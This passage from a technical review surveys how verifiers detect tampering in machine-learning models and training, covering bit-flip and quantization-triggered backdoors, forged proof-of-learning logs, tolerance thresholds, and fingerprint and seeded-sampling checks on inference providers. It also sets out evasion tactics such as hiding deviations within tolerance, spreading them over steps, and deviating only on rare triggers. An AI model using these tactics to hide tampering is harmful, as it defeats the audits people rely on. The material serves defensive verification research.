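| One bit, Guo and colleagues | 1 | about 0.0001 | Destroyed |
| Two chosen answers, Guo and colleagues | 3–14 | about 0.0002–0.0004 | Largely intact |
| One token's embedding, Liu and Tsai | Up to about 1,500 | about 0.00006 | Not tested |
| Backdoor, Jin and colleagues | All | Orders of magnitude above honest error | Intact on clean inputs |

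The one-bit attack makes a tiny change, whether measured by the number of weights altered or by L2 norm, but anyone who uses the model will notice it within a few questions. This makes it suitable for sabotage but useless for a backdoor. Users would notice nothing wrong with AFTUNE's backdoored models, but the verifier's L2 check would detect the changes. Those changes may be larger partly because they have to keep clean answers correct, which the one-bit attack doesn't, and partly because the optimizer spread them over all the weights.

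A change can also be small for each weight and still large in total. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, prepared models that behaved normally at full precision but became malicious when compressed to GGUF. The two versions differed by no more than about the ordinary error of compression, yet the rate of insecure code rose by 88.7 percentage points. With a typical 4-bit step of 0.27σ, rounding alone gives a relative L2 change of roughly 0.08, hundreds of times larger than the estimates for the bit flips. No tolerance on the compression step would prevent this attack, because compressing the model correctly produces the malicious version. The attack may be hard to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and did not get a working backdoor.

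Even the number of changed values can be ambiguous. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers and brought a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters to 91% on school mathematics problems. The training was benign. Each of those numbers adjusts many weights together, so a verifier who counted altered weights would find a great many, although the trained numbers take up only 26 bytes.

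Testing whether an altered model still gives ordinary answers also takes care, because an accuracy score can miss the damage. Wang and colleagues flipped, one at a time, 64 bits chosen by one selection method. For at least 14 of them, Llama-2-7B lost less than a tenth of its accuracy but repeated a single answer for more than half of the questions.

The selective bit-flip attack is the hardest to detect with a numerical tolerance, because it needs few changes, probably has a small L2 norm and leaves most other abilities working. Its weakness is that each individual change is relatively large. Float32 rounds a weight by at most about six parts in 100 million, so if honest recomputation reproduced each weight to nearly that precision, a limit on the change in each weight could catch almost any useful flip. However, errors can grow well beyond a single rounding during training, and none of these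 studies tested selective flips against such a limit.

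## Forged training records: theory and experiments

A prover can also leave the weights alone and lie about the data that produced them. It may want to deny training on copyrighted or private material, or falsely claim to have removed someone's records. To do this, it only needs a false training history whose steps match a recomputation to within the tolerance.

### How proof of learning works

Proof of learning is a way of documenting a training run so that an outsider can check it. As Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, the prover keeps a log of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the batch of examples used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. In training, a batch is the group of examples whose gradients the prover averages to make one update. A gradient lists, for every weight,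 how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method,

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch.

To check a step, the verifier loads the logged weights, applies the update with the logged batch, and measures the L2 distance between the result and the next logged checkpoint. The step passes if the distance is at most the tolerance e. A pass makes the step plausible, but a different batch might have led to almost the same weights.

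The method was meant to settle who trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent the entire training path behind them. Thudi and colleagues point out that an owner who wants to hide some data has a much easier task, because the owner already has a genuine log and only needs to alter the steps that used the data.

### What counts as a forgery

Write U(w, B) for the weights that result from updating w with batch B. A forged log keeps every checkpoint w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, but replaces at least one real batch with a different batch B′. It passes if, at every step t,

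‖wₜ₊₁ − U(wₜ, B′ₜ)‖ ≤ e.

Thudi and colleagues extend the definition to whole datasets. Dataset D′ forges dataset D if the prover can turn every exact log from D into a passing log that uses only batches from D′.

In SGD, the real and the forged update start from the same weights, so they differ only by the learning rate times the difference between their average gradients. Ignoring rounding, a forgery passes if the gradients differ by at most the tolerance e divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and e of 10⁻⁶, the gradients have to agree to within 10⁻⁴. If the tolerance is ten times tighter, they have to agree ten times more closely. A prover can cancel this effect by claiming a learning rate ten times smaller, unless the verifier lowers e to match.

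### Forged batches exist at any non-zero tolerance

Thudi and colleagues proved that for any e above zero, however small, the probability that one dataset forges another approaches 1 as the batches grow. The proof assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, and that the number and length of the possible logs are limited. It rests on the fact that averages of many examples resemble each other:

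1. Treat the update from a single random example as a random vector, and let σ² be its total variance, summed over all the weights.
2. The average over a batch of b examples has a total variance of σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it lies more than e/2 from the mean is at most 4σ²/(be²).
3. If the real batch and a substitute both lie within e/2 of the mean, they lie within e of each other, and the substitute passes.
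4. As b grows, the chance of failure at each step falls to zero, and so does the chance of failure anywhere in a log of limited length.

They conclude from this that a log can't prove which data trained a model. They state that this conclusion assumes floating-point error prevents the verifier from setting e to zero.

The proof requires enormous batches. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient of a single example typically differs from the mean by 1, so that σ is 0.01. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees with 99% probability that a batch is close enough to the mean only if the batch has at least 40 billion examples. For 10⁻⁷, it takes 4 trillion. The inequality is pessimistic, but even the typical distance between two random batches, σ√(2/b), doesn't fall to 10⁻⁶ until b reaches 200 million. Making the tolerance 10 times tighter therefore raises the batch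 size at which random substitutes start to pass by a factor of 100, though it can't make forgery impossible in principle.

A prover can also try many substitute batches and keep the best. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, searching for batches that didn't contain a chosen image. With batches of 1,000, they got errors of about 10⁻⁶, before any hardware noise. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the error by orders of magnitude, but a larger pool of images reduced it only slightly.

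Trying more candidates also helps only to a limited extent, because a substitute has to match the real gradient in many directions at once. If k independent directions matter, the best of M random candidates is closer than a typical one by a factor of about M^(1/k). For a million candidates, that factor is about 4 when k is 10, but only 1.15 when k is 100.

### How rare a forged example is

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how much of the space of possible examples could substitute for a given one. They call an example a forging point if its gradient is within a tolerance e of the original's gradient. Their main result is a set of upper limits on the volume of all forging points. In these limits, d is the number of values in an example (784 pixels for an MNIST image).

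| Setting | Volume shrinks at least as fast as | Effect on the bound of a tenfold tighter e, for d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and one-layer networks | e | 10 times smaller |
| The same models, with e small compared with the gradient | eᵈ | 10⁷⁸⁴ times smaller |
| Smooth models in general | e^((d−r)/2) | 10³⁹¹ times smaller if r = 2 |

The number r is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change with little effect on its gradient. Dixit and colleagues found r = 2 for linear regression. In a model whose output barely depends on most of the variation in its input, r could be close to d, and the exponent would be close to zero. With the constants Dixit and colleagues suggest, the eᵈ result also requires e to be at most half the length of the original gradient. An example the model has already learned has a gradient near zero and may fail that condition, in which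 case many other well-learned examples could replace it.

Forgeries can be easy to find even when they occupy very little volume, as linear regression shows. The model predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the gradient for one example is the prediction error times the input vector. If someone doubles every input and picks a label that halves the error, the gradient stays the same. Any other nonzero scaling factor works the same way, so there are infinitely many exact forgeries, all on curves whose volume is zero. A small change to the model, adding a constant term, removes all of them except the original example.

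Dixit and colleagues accept that a forger can construct forging points by solving the equations. But they claim that examples drawn from ordinary data will almost never be forging points, so a forger has to use unusual examples, which an auditor might detect with statistical tests on the claimed data.

### The argument for a tolerance of zero

Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argued that the tolerance itself creates the problem. They derived conditions that a verifier can check efficiently on an actual checkpoint. If the conditions hold, they prove that no other set of samples from the data gives exactly the same update. They held at every checkpoint the team sampled, including ones that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. In a talk, Baluta compared the property to collision resistance in a hash function and proposed using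 the test in copyright disputes.

Existing forging attacks fail when e = 0, because all of them leave some error. The team argues that e should be zero because floating-point arithmetic is deterministic. An honest run repeats exactly given the same random seeds, software and hardware, so any discrepancy is evidence of foul play.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues accept that zero tolerance may be necessary where the stakes are high, as in medicine, but call it unrealistic as a general rule because the original hardware is often unavailable. This objection is now weaker for small models, because *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact replication of training across three types of GPU.

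Even requiring an exact match can't expose a swap between two copies of the same document, because both produce an identical update. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, raise this problem for cryptographic proofs of training, which check the arithmetic exactly but don't stop a trainer from picking convenient batches. They propose choosing batches with publicly verifiable randomness, so that the trainer can't redraw until it gets a convenient batch. Because near-duplicates would still get through, they also want the trainer to prove how similar each example's update is to that of the deleted data, and to flag those that are too close.

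### Looking outside the dataset

The proofs by Baluta and colleagues cover substitutes drawn from the existing data. Suliman and colleagues asked whether a forger could do better by inventing examples. For fully connected networks, they proved that it can't when the batch holds a single example with an ordinary class label, since no two such examples give the same gradient. Larger batches are different. If each example has d values, the batch has b examples and the first hidden layer has h units, infinitely many altered batches have exactly the same gradient whenever

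db > h(d + b).

The left side counts the numbers the forger can adjust, and the right side counts the equations those numbers must satisfy to keep the first layer's outputs and gradient the same. When there are more unknowns than equations, solutions are guaranteed. For MNIST images in batches of 32 and a hidden layer of eight units, the forger has 25,088 unknowns and 6,528 equations. With 100 hidden units, the batch would need at least 115 images for the unknowns to outnumber the equations. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, that never happens, but a forgery may still exist.

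Suliman and colleagues built forged batches of this sort with errors of about 10⁻⁷, which is within the normal noise between two GPUs, so a numerical tolerance set at that level would accept them. But the forged pixel values needn't be whole numbers from 0 to 255, as real images require, so a verifier can reject them by checking the data format, without recomputing anything. Nobody has an efficient way to find forged batches that are also valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that none exists. An earlier paper, *Data Forging Is Harder than You Think*, treats forging as an optimization problem, and Suliman and colleagues report that previous attempts to match gradients by optimization did not get close enough. Text should be even harder to adjust this way, because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

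The theoretical results are compatible because they answer different questions. Thudi and colleagues proved that forgeries exist under certain conditions. Dixit and colleagues bounded the volume that forgeries occupy, which determines how often a random example would be one. Neither result shows how hard forgeries are to find for an adversary who searches for them. In linear regression, the search is trivial even though the forgeries have no volume. By contrast, every hash function has collisions, because there are more possible files than hashes, yet nobody can find one for a good hash function. No one has proved that valid forged batches are similarly hard to find, so the best available evidence is how well actual attacks perform.

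### Forging errors and honest noise

To judge the published attacks, Suliman and colleagues first measured the numerical error in honest recomputation. They trained four models with a learning rate of 0.01, recomputed each logged step ten times and kept the largest L2 distance from the logged checkpoint. In float32 this distance was never much above 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet with batches of 100 it was about 10⁻⁸. The distance was considerably larger at lower precision.

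| Model and data | Parameters | Largest honest error, float16 | Largest honest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Not given |
| VGGmini, small photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Neither model size nor batch size had a clear effect on the noise. The 16-bit figures are for mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers for only part of the computation.

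They then ran the published attacks on the same training logs. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging error was larger than the largest honest error by at least four orders of magnitude in float32 and float16, and by two in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the noise would have caught all of these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues put the error of existing attacks at around 10⁻², far above the 10⁻⁶ that Thudi and colleagues reported for LeNet5, so how well an attack works seems to depend a lot on the set-up. But even 10⁻⁶ is about 100 times the noise that Suliman and colleagues measured for LeNet on a single GPU.

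Replacing one example is much easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. The error is then

learning rate/b × ‖gradient of the old example − gradient of the new one‖.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, a forgery fits within noise of 10⁻⁷ only if the gradients of the original example and its replacement differ by less than 0.001. With batches of 2,000, they can differ by up to 0.02. In bfloat16, where the noise for LeNet is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, they can differ by up to 0.66 even with batches of 100. That may be enough to replace an example that had a real influence on the model.

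The measurements follow this pattern. For single examples in bfloat16, the forging error was about the same size as the noise in honest training or one order of magnitude larger. In float32, it was one to nearly five orders of magnitude larger than the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. Errors were small when the model already handled the example well, because its gradient was small and another example with a small gradient could replace it. They were large early in training, when most gradients are still large.

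This variation favours the verifier. Training usually makes many passes over the data, called epochs. An example used in 20 epochs appears in 20 batches, and the forger has to replace it in all of them, including the early ones. A verifier who can't recompute every step should therefore check a larger share of the early steps.

It is less clear how far these results apply to large language models, since the biggest model tested had under six million parameters. A single document is easier to hide in a language model's training because a batch may contain thousands of documents, which dilutes each one's effect, and because developers often train in low-precision bfloat16. Replacing a large collection, such as all the books from one publisher, should be much harder to hide because it would affect many examples in many batches.

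### When an honest prover fails

Suliman and colleagues also give an example of a threshold that is too tight. A verifier with an RTX 4090 GPU recomputes LeNet's training steps, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ and sets the threshold e to that value. An honest prover then submits a log of training done on a Tesla V100. The error between the two chips is about 10⁻⁷, so the verifier rejects the log even though it is truthful.

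Switching off auto-tuning removed all the error on a single chip but increased the error between the two chips to 10⁻⁶. A verifier that saw perfect agreement in its own tests and set e to zero would reject the honest log by an even wider margin. If it raised e to 10⁻⁶ instead, it would accept honest provers with either chip, but a forger could replace one example in a batch of 100 with another whose gradient differs by up to 0.01, compared with 0.0001 at the original threshold.

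The verifier can avoid much of this trade-off by setting a separate tolerance for each pair of chips and requiring the prover to commit to its hardware before training. A prover might lie about its chip to get a looser tolerance. The most it could get is the tolerance for the noisiest pair the verifier allows, so the verifier could limit the gain by excluding unusually noisy chips.

### Attacks that invent the whole path

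Forging keeps the real checkpoints, but other published attacks on proof of learning invent the checkpoints as well. Suliman and colleagues review two of them. In one, the adversary spaces false checkpoints less than the tolerance e apart and alters public data until its gradients are almost zero. In the other, the adversary uses a learning rate so small that every update is negligible whatever the data. Both attacks work because a check proves nothing when the update is smaller than the tolerance.

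The objections to these attacks are practical. Both require the adversary to know e in advance. The first fails when the verifier demands checkpoints at short intervals, and its altered images are not guaranteed to be valid. A learning rate close to zero would look suspicious in any log. Reordering genuine batches would leave no such traces, but researchers who tried to reach a chosen final model this way found that it was unlikely to work.

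Tightening the tolerance e makes an invented path longer. If the starting and final weights are a distance of 10 apart and each step can cover at most e, the path needs at least 1,000 steps for e = 10⁻² and ten million for e = 10⁻⁶. A log with ten million tiny steps takes a lot of work to produce and is easy to recognize. The verifier can also compare e with the length of each claimed update and refuse to count any step where the two are similar.

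### How small deviations add up

A prover that changes the weights can spread its tampering over many steps, as it could over the training blocks in AFTUNE. Suppose each of T steps deviates from the exact update by e. Honest, independent deviations partly cancel and typically total e√T. If a prover pushes in the same direction every time, the total is eT. For T = 10,000, that is 100e for the honest run and 10,000e for the dishonest one.

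These figures assume that the honest errors average zero, that all deviations are the same size, and that later training leaves earlier deviations unchanged. Real training may shrink or amplify them. The next table shows the totals after 10,000 steps if each step shrinks or amplifies all earlier deviations by 0.1%.

| Effect of each step on earlier deviations | Honest total | Deliberate total |
|---|---|---|
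| None | 100e | 10,000e |
| Shrinks them by 0.1% | 22e | 1,000e |
| Amplifies them by 0.1% | 490,000e | 22,000,000e |

There is evidence that small changes to training can stay small and that they can grow. Dixit and colleagues proved that replacing one training example can leave the final weights about as close to the originals as they were after the first altered update, under conditions that include a bowl-shaped training loss and a small enough learning rate. Baluta and colleagues found in experiments that small errors grew during training until the final models differed noticeably. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses overall, although they may behave that way near the end of training.

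The assumption of independence can also fail. If one chip's rounding is slightly biased compared with another's, the errors in honest training share a direction and grow with T as well. A verifier who expected them to grow with √T would accuse an honest prover.

Where the assumptions do hold, the verifier can use the difference in growth by replaying 10,000 steps in one go and comparing only the endpoints, instead of restarting at every checkpoint. With a limit of 100e on the total, a prover pushing steadily in one direction could deviate by only e/100 per step. However, the verifier has to recompute all 10,000 steps, and if training amplifies errors strongly, the noise in an honest run may be too large by the end for the comparison to be useful.

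### Keeping a ledger of tolerated deviation

A verifier can also limit the total deviation directly by recording how much it has let through. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, built such a system for differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can influence a model. At each step, the trainer clips every example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the results and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a motive to cheat while still advertising the privacy guarantee.

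In their system, an untrusted GPU computes and clips the gradients. A trusted execution environment on the CPU keeps the weights, adds the noise, and recomputes a random 10% of the steps. The GPU has to submit its result before the trusted environment decides whether to check it.

A single tolerance works badly here. On most steps the honest difference between GPU and CPU is tiny, but on rare steps it is ten times larger, typically because an example's gradient is almost exactly C long and a rounding difference changes how much the machine clips it. One threshold would either abort honest runs on the rare steps or give a dishonest GPU ten times the room on all the others. Ge and colleagues therefore use several rules:

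1. The trusted side rejects any submission longer than C, apart from a small allowance for rounding. This applies to every step, checked or not.
2. On a checked step, it recomputes the gradient in float32 and divides the difference by C. If the result is below a first threshold, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total. It aborts training when that total exceeds a fixed limit.
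3. If the difference is above the threshold, it recomputes the step in float64. It accepts the step only if the submission is close to this more precise result, and it counts how often this happens. Too many such cases also end the run.

For CIFAR-10, where the honest differences had no long tail, they replaced the float64 stage with a second float32 limit.

The ledger records only checked steps, but it also limits deviations in unchecked steps because the GPU can't predict which steps will be checked. The table gives the resulting budgets for the whole run, including unchecked steps. One unit is a deviation of length C, the maximum gradient length the system allows.

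| Model | Budget for tolerated deviation | Chance that a run exceeds it and is still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text classifier) | 5.48 | At most 5% |
| GPT-2 (language model) | 9.50 | At most 5% |
| Image classifier for CIFAR-10 | 2.51 | At most 5% |

For GPT-2, deviations hidden within the tolerance can add up to at most 9.5 maximum-length gradients over the entire run. On CIFAR-10, which took 5,000 steps, the bound averages 0.0005 units per step. The bound holds even if the GPU adapts its behaviour to earlier results and a cheater's deviations don't resemble the noise from honest training.

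The budget also affects the chance of catching larger deviations. With 10% of steps checked, the chance of catching a GPU that submits 40 fully forged gradients is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.52%. If tolerated deviations could replace ten of those forgeries, the GPU would need only 30, and the chance of catching it would fall to 95.76%. Ge and colleagues assume here that one unit of tolerated deviation is equivalent to one full forgery, which roughly matched their measurements.

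To find out what an attacker could gain, the researchers steered private training towards a model trained without privacy. With 50 forged steps, accuracy or text quality improved by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. All three budgets are far below 50 units, so hidden deviations alone should help this kind of attacker very little. For language models, the protection added only 4.4–14.9% to the training time, while training entirely inside the trusted environment took eight to nine times as long.

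A cheater with another aim might do more harm with the same budget. Ge and colleagues calculate that if a trainer devoted its forged steps to exposing one person's data, the privacy loss could be hundreds of times the advertised level in the worst case. They think this is unlikely for a company that only wants a better model, and they measured no extra leakage from the attacks they tried. The ledger measures only the length of a deviation, so it doesn't show whether the deviation is harmless or aimed at a particular person.

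Honest runs also use up the budget. The ledger adds the lengths of the deviations, which are never negative, so honest errors can't cancel as they do in the weights. The honest total therefore grows with T instead of √T, so the limits apply only to runs of the length used for calibration, and longer runs need larger limits. A ledger that added the deviations as vectors would let honest errors cancel and make a steady push in one direction stand out, but it would have to store a running total as large as the weights being trained. An attacker could also evade it by changing direction, though this would weaken the push.

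## Attack cost and plausible deniability in detection studies

Even where some tampering fits within the tolerance, a tighter one may make cheating more expensive or leave a cheater with fewer excuses.

### Provers that fear exposure

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert adversary, a party that will cheat in any way it can but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind businesses and political actors that can't risk losing their reputation. In their model, a protocol has deterrence factor D if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least D. This guarantee has to cover every method of cheating, including methods designed to evade the protocol's own checks. Detection studies usually measure only how often one test catches a few particular deviations.

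Deniability matters to a covert adversary because its punishment depends on whether others believe the accusation. Aumann and Lindell therefore require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, since a cheater could otherwise blame a glitch. Suppose that 1% of provers cheat and a test catches 90% of them. If the test also flags 1% of honest provers, only about 48% of flagged provers are cheats, so any of them can point out that most flagged provers are innocent. The share of cheats rises to 90% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and to more than 99.9% with a rate of one in a million.

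Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, consider what happens when the victim can prove the cheating to outsiders. If honest work is worth H to a prover, undetected cheating C and detected cheating F, honesty pays better on average when

D > (C − H)/(C − F).

Suppose the payoff is H = 1 for honesty, C = 2 for undetected cheating and F = 0 for cheating that only the verifier learns of. The verifier then has to catch more than half of all attempts to make cheating worse than honesty on average. If public proof would lower F to −8, catching just over 10% is enough.

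A believable excuse makes detection much less of a deterrent. If a prover caught cheating has a 50% chance of explaining it away and keeping its gains, the detection rate needed to remove the incentive to cheat doubles to 20%. If the chance is 90%, even certain detection leaves cheating as profitable on average as honesty.

### Four costs of cheating

A tighter tolerance can add to four costs, and researchers have measured only some aspects of them.

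| Cost to the prover | Measured | Only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a perturbation for each query | How long ordinary inference takes | That the attack is too slow for live services and costs more than the fee |
| Losing the savings from a cheaper model | How quickly tests detect compressed models | That passing the tests costs as much as honest work |
| Keeping changes small at every checked point | How far attacks get under different thresholds | How much extra computing the search takes |
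| Risking exposure at each audit | Detection rates for particular deviations | How strongly penalties deter real provers |

The best measurements concern small changes at many checked points. In TAO's tests, how far an attacker could move the answer fell almost in proportion to the thresholds, so tighter thresholds keep a dishonest prover's answer closer to the honest one. That doesn't establish how much computing an attack takes, which also affects the choice of defence. An attack that fails however much computing is used calls for a different defence from one that succeeds after an hour.

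The savings from a cheaper model matter most to a provider that cheats for money. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose that providers send short fingerprints of their activations with each answer. They argue that a provider using a degraded model would save nothing, because it would also have to run the correct model to produce valid fingerprints. This claim seems too strong. As they also note, a fingerprint shows only that the activations match the text, and a model can process a finished text at three to five times the throughput of writing one. The extra run might therefore cost a fifth to a third as much as honest generation, which would cancel a small saving but only reduce a large one.

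Cankaya gives a formula for the risk of exposure. If a prover misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier audits k records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1%, an audit of 3,200 records includes a false one about 96% of the time, however many records there are in total.

The formula assumes that the verifier recognizes every false record it picks. If it recognizes only a fraction r, because the other deviations fit within its tolerance, p becomes pr. With r = 10%, the same audit succeeds only 27% of the time, and the verifier needs 32,000 records to get back to 96%. If r = 0, more audits don't help. A tighter tolerance raises r, so it can substitute for a larger audit.

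*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a financial penalty to this risk. In its network of independent computers, each operator posts a deposit, commits to the activations their machine computes, and can lose the deposit if an audit finds incorrect work. Operators can't tell whether a job is a customer's request or a check on another machine, which makes selective cheating harder. But, as in TAO, they don't risk their deposit if their machine's deviations stay within the tolerance.

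The compute needed for checking limits how many audits a verifier can run. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for generation. They calculate this by dividing the length of the prompt by the length of the whole text, although the verifier has to process the whole text. The throughput figures from Karvonen and colleagues suggest 20–33% instead. At that rate, checking one request in 20 would add 1–1.7% to total compute, which is still practical.

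### What a shared random seed adds

When a service draws tokens at random, many different answers are legitimate, and a verifier that sees just the text can judge only whether each token was plausible. For Llama 3.1 8B, honestly drawn tokens had an average negative log-probability of 0.51, so a 300-token answer is one of roughly e¹⁵³, or 10⁶⁶, that the model was about equally likely to give.

Token-DiFR, the text-based method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, removes most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers in advance:

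1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, a number from which both can generate the same sequence of random numbers.
2. For each token, the provider adds a random number to every logit, scaled by the temperature (a setting for how random the output should be), and picks the token with the highest total.
3. The verifier feeds the finished text into its own copy of the model, adds the same random numbers to its logits and finds the token that should have won.
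4. The score for that position is the difference between the winner's total and the claimed token's total. It is zero if they are the same token.

With a shared seed, about 99% of the tokens from honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B matched the verifier's choice. A 300-token answer would contain about three mismatches, each usually with only two or three candidate tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts and up to 512 output tokens per prompt. They averaged the scores over batches of tokens and used the AUC to measure how well the averages separated honest from altered set-ups. The AUC is the chance that a random altered batch scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with honest runs from several GPU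 set-ups. The 8-bit cache is a milder shortcut that compresses only the attention values stored for earlier tokens. The columns marked "strict" count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Tokens in batch | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
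| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The main result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The strict figures matter more for a verifier that intends to accuse someone, and meeting them takes closer to 1,000 tokens. The team drew the tokens in each batch at random from many answers. Tokens from a single answer may be more alike, so one answer of 300 tokens may give less evidence than the table indicates.

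Activations provide evidence much faster, because they differ even where the chosen token is the same. Activation-DiFR, the fingerprint method, multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know, which shortens the vector but roughly preserves distances. The verifier then measures the L2 distance between the provider's short vector and its own. Two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache.

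Karvonen and colleagues tested quantization, which alters nearly all of a model's weights, as well as wrong seeds, wrong sampling settings and simulated bugs. They did not test small, deliberate changes to the weights. Their results therefore support the claim that seeded checks make it hard to profit from a cheaper model, but don't show that the checks would detect a backdoor or an edit to a few weights.

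In one adversarial test, a provider running a compressed model adjusted its temperature until the average probability of its tokens matched that of the honest model. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression. The adjustment slightly raised the average seeded score for the 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Hiding from one statistic may therefore make a provider easier to detect with another, although the experiment covered only this simple disguise.

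### How honest noise slows detection

The same study directly measured how much a verifier gains from less noise. To detect the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999, the verifier needed fingerprints averaging 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200 GPUs. When the provider used an A100 instead, the verifier needed 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much. For an AUC of 0.9999, the ratio was 80.

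The average Token-DiFR score also failed to reveal small deviations when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 at the strict false-alarm rate, even with 10,000 tokens, whereas a few thousand were enough when the hardware and software matched. A test based on the average log-probability of the tokens still detected the change in the mixed setting, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests side by side.

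Software can affect the score more than hardware does. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with a different program, from Hugging Face, its average score was 0.06, against 0.05 for the 4-bit model. A threshold loose enough to accept that program would also have accepted 4-bit compression. The team left these runs out of its main comparison and argues that users have to decide whether to count such differences as noise.

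### Evidence from many checks

A deviation too small to stand out in one comparison can become obvious in the average of many. Suppose that honest differences average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a prover shifts every one of them by s. The average of n independent checks has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, while the shift stays at s. The number of checks needed is

n = ((3.09 + 1.28)/s)²,

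where 3.09 sets the false-alarm rate at 0.1% and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the shift.

| Shift s, in standard deviations | Chance that one check raises the alarm | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.10% | – |
| 1 | 1.8% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.26% | about 210 |
| 0.1 | 0.14% | about 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 0.10% | about 190,000 |

A steady shift of 0.1 standard deviations is almost impossible to detect in a single check, but 1,900 checks usually reveal it. The requirement that a tolerance lie between the noise in honest runs and the smallest harmful change applies only to single comparisons, because a verifier that keeps a record of its checks can detect a steady deviation well below the noise.

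Reducing the noise makes tampering much easier to detect, because the number of checks required is proportional to the square of the noise. Suppose a prover shifts a logit margin by 0.0063 at every position. In bfloat16, where honest margins typically change by 0.063 between GPUs, the verifier would need a few thousand checks. In float32, where they change by no more than 0.000036, one check would be enough.

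If the verifier lowers the threshold without reducing the noise, and the prover responds by making its shift ten times smaller, the verifier needs 100 times as many checks to find it. The smaller shift also reduces the prover's reach roughly tenfold. The verifier still gains because the lower threshold limits each change, even though detection doesn't improve.

A regulator that tests 1,000 honest providers every month at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag one a month on average. It could require a second test on fresh data before accusing a provider, which would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a million if the two tests were independent.

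### When more checks don't help

Averaging over many requests can reveal a deviation only if some of those requests show it. A prover might depart from its committed model only when a request contains a rare trigger. If one request in a million contains the trigger, an audit of 3,200 random requests has about a 0.3% chance of including one.

To catch rare but large deviations, the verifier should look at extreme scores instead of the average. If one check in 1,000 deviates by ten standard deviations, the average shifts by only 0.01, and detecting that takes about 190,000 checks. If the verifier instead flags any single deviation above five standard deviations, about 2,300 checks give a 90% chance of catching one. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated bug that made the sampler choose at random between the two most likely candidates for 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B,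 the average score did not reveal the bug, but counting only scores above the 99.99th percentile detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

Correlated noise is a problem because it makes many checks count as few. If every pair of checks has a correlation of ρ, then n checks are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.01, 1,900 checks are worth 95, and no number of them is worth more than 100. The verifier could then never detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations at the rates above. Correlations like this can arise when all the checks come from the same chip, whose rounding may lean slightly one way.

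Such a consistent bias can also produce false accusations. Karvonen and colleagues found small but consistent differences between GPU types, which let some tests do slightly better than chance at distinguishing set-ups that should have looked the same. A verifier that accumulated enough of this evidence would accuse an honest provider simply because it used a different GPU. The verifier can reduce this problem by calibrating each GPU type separately and spreading its checks over many machines and days.

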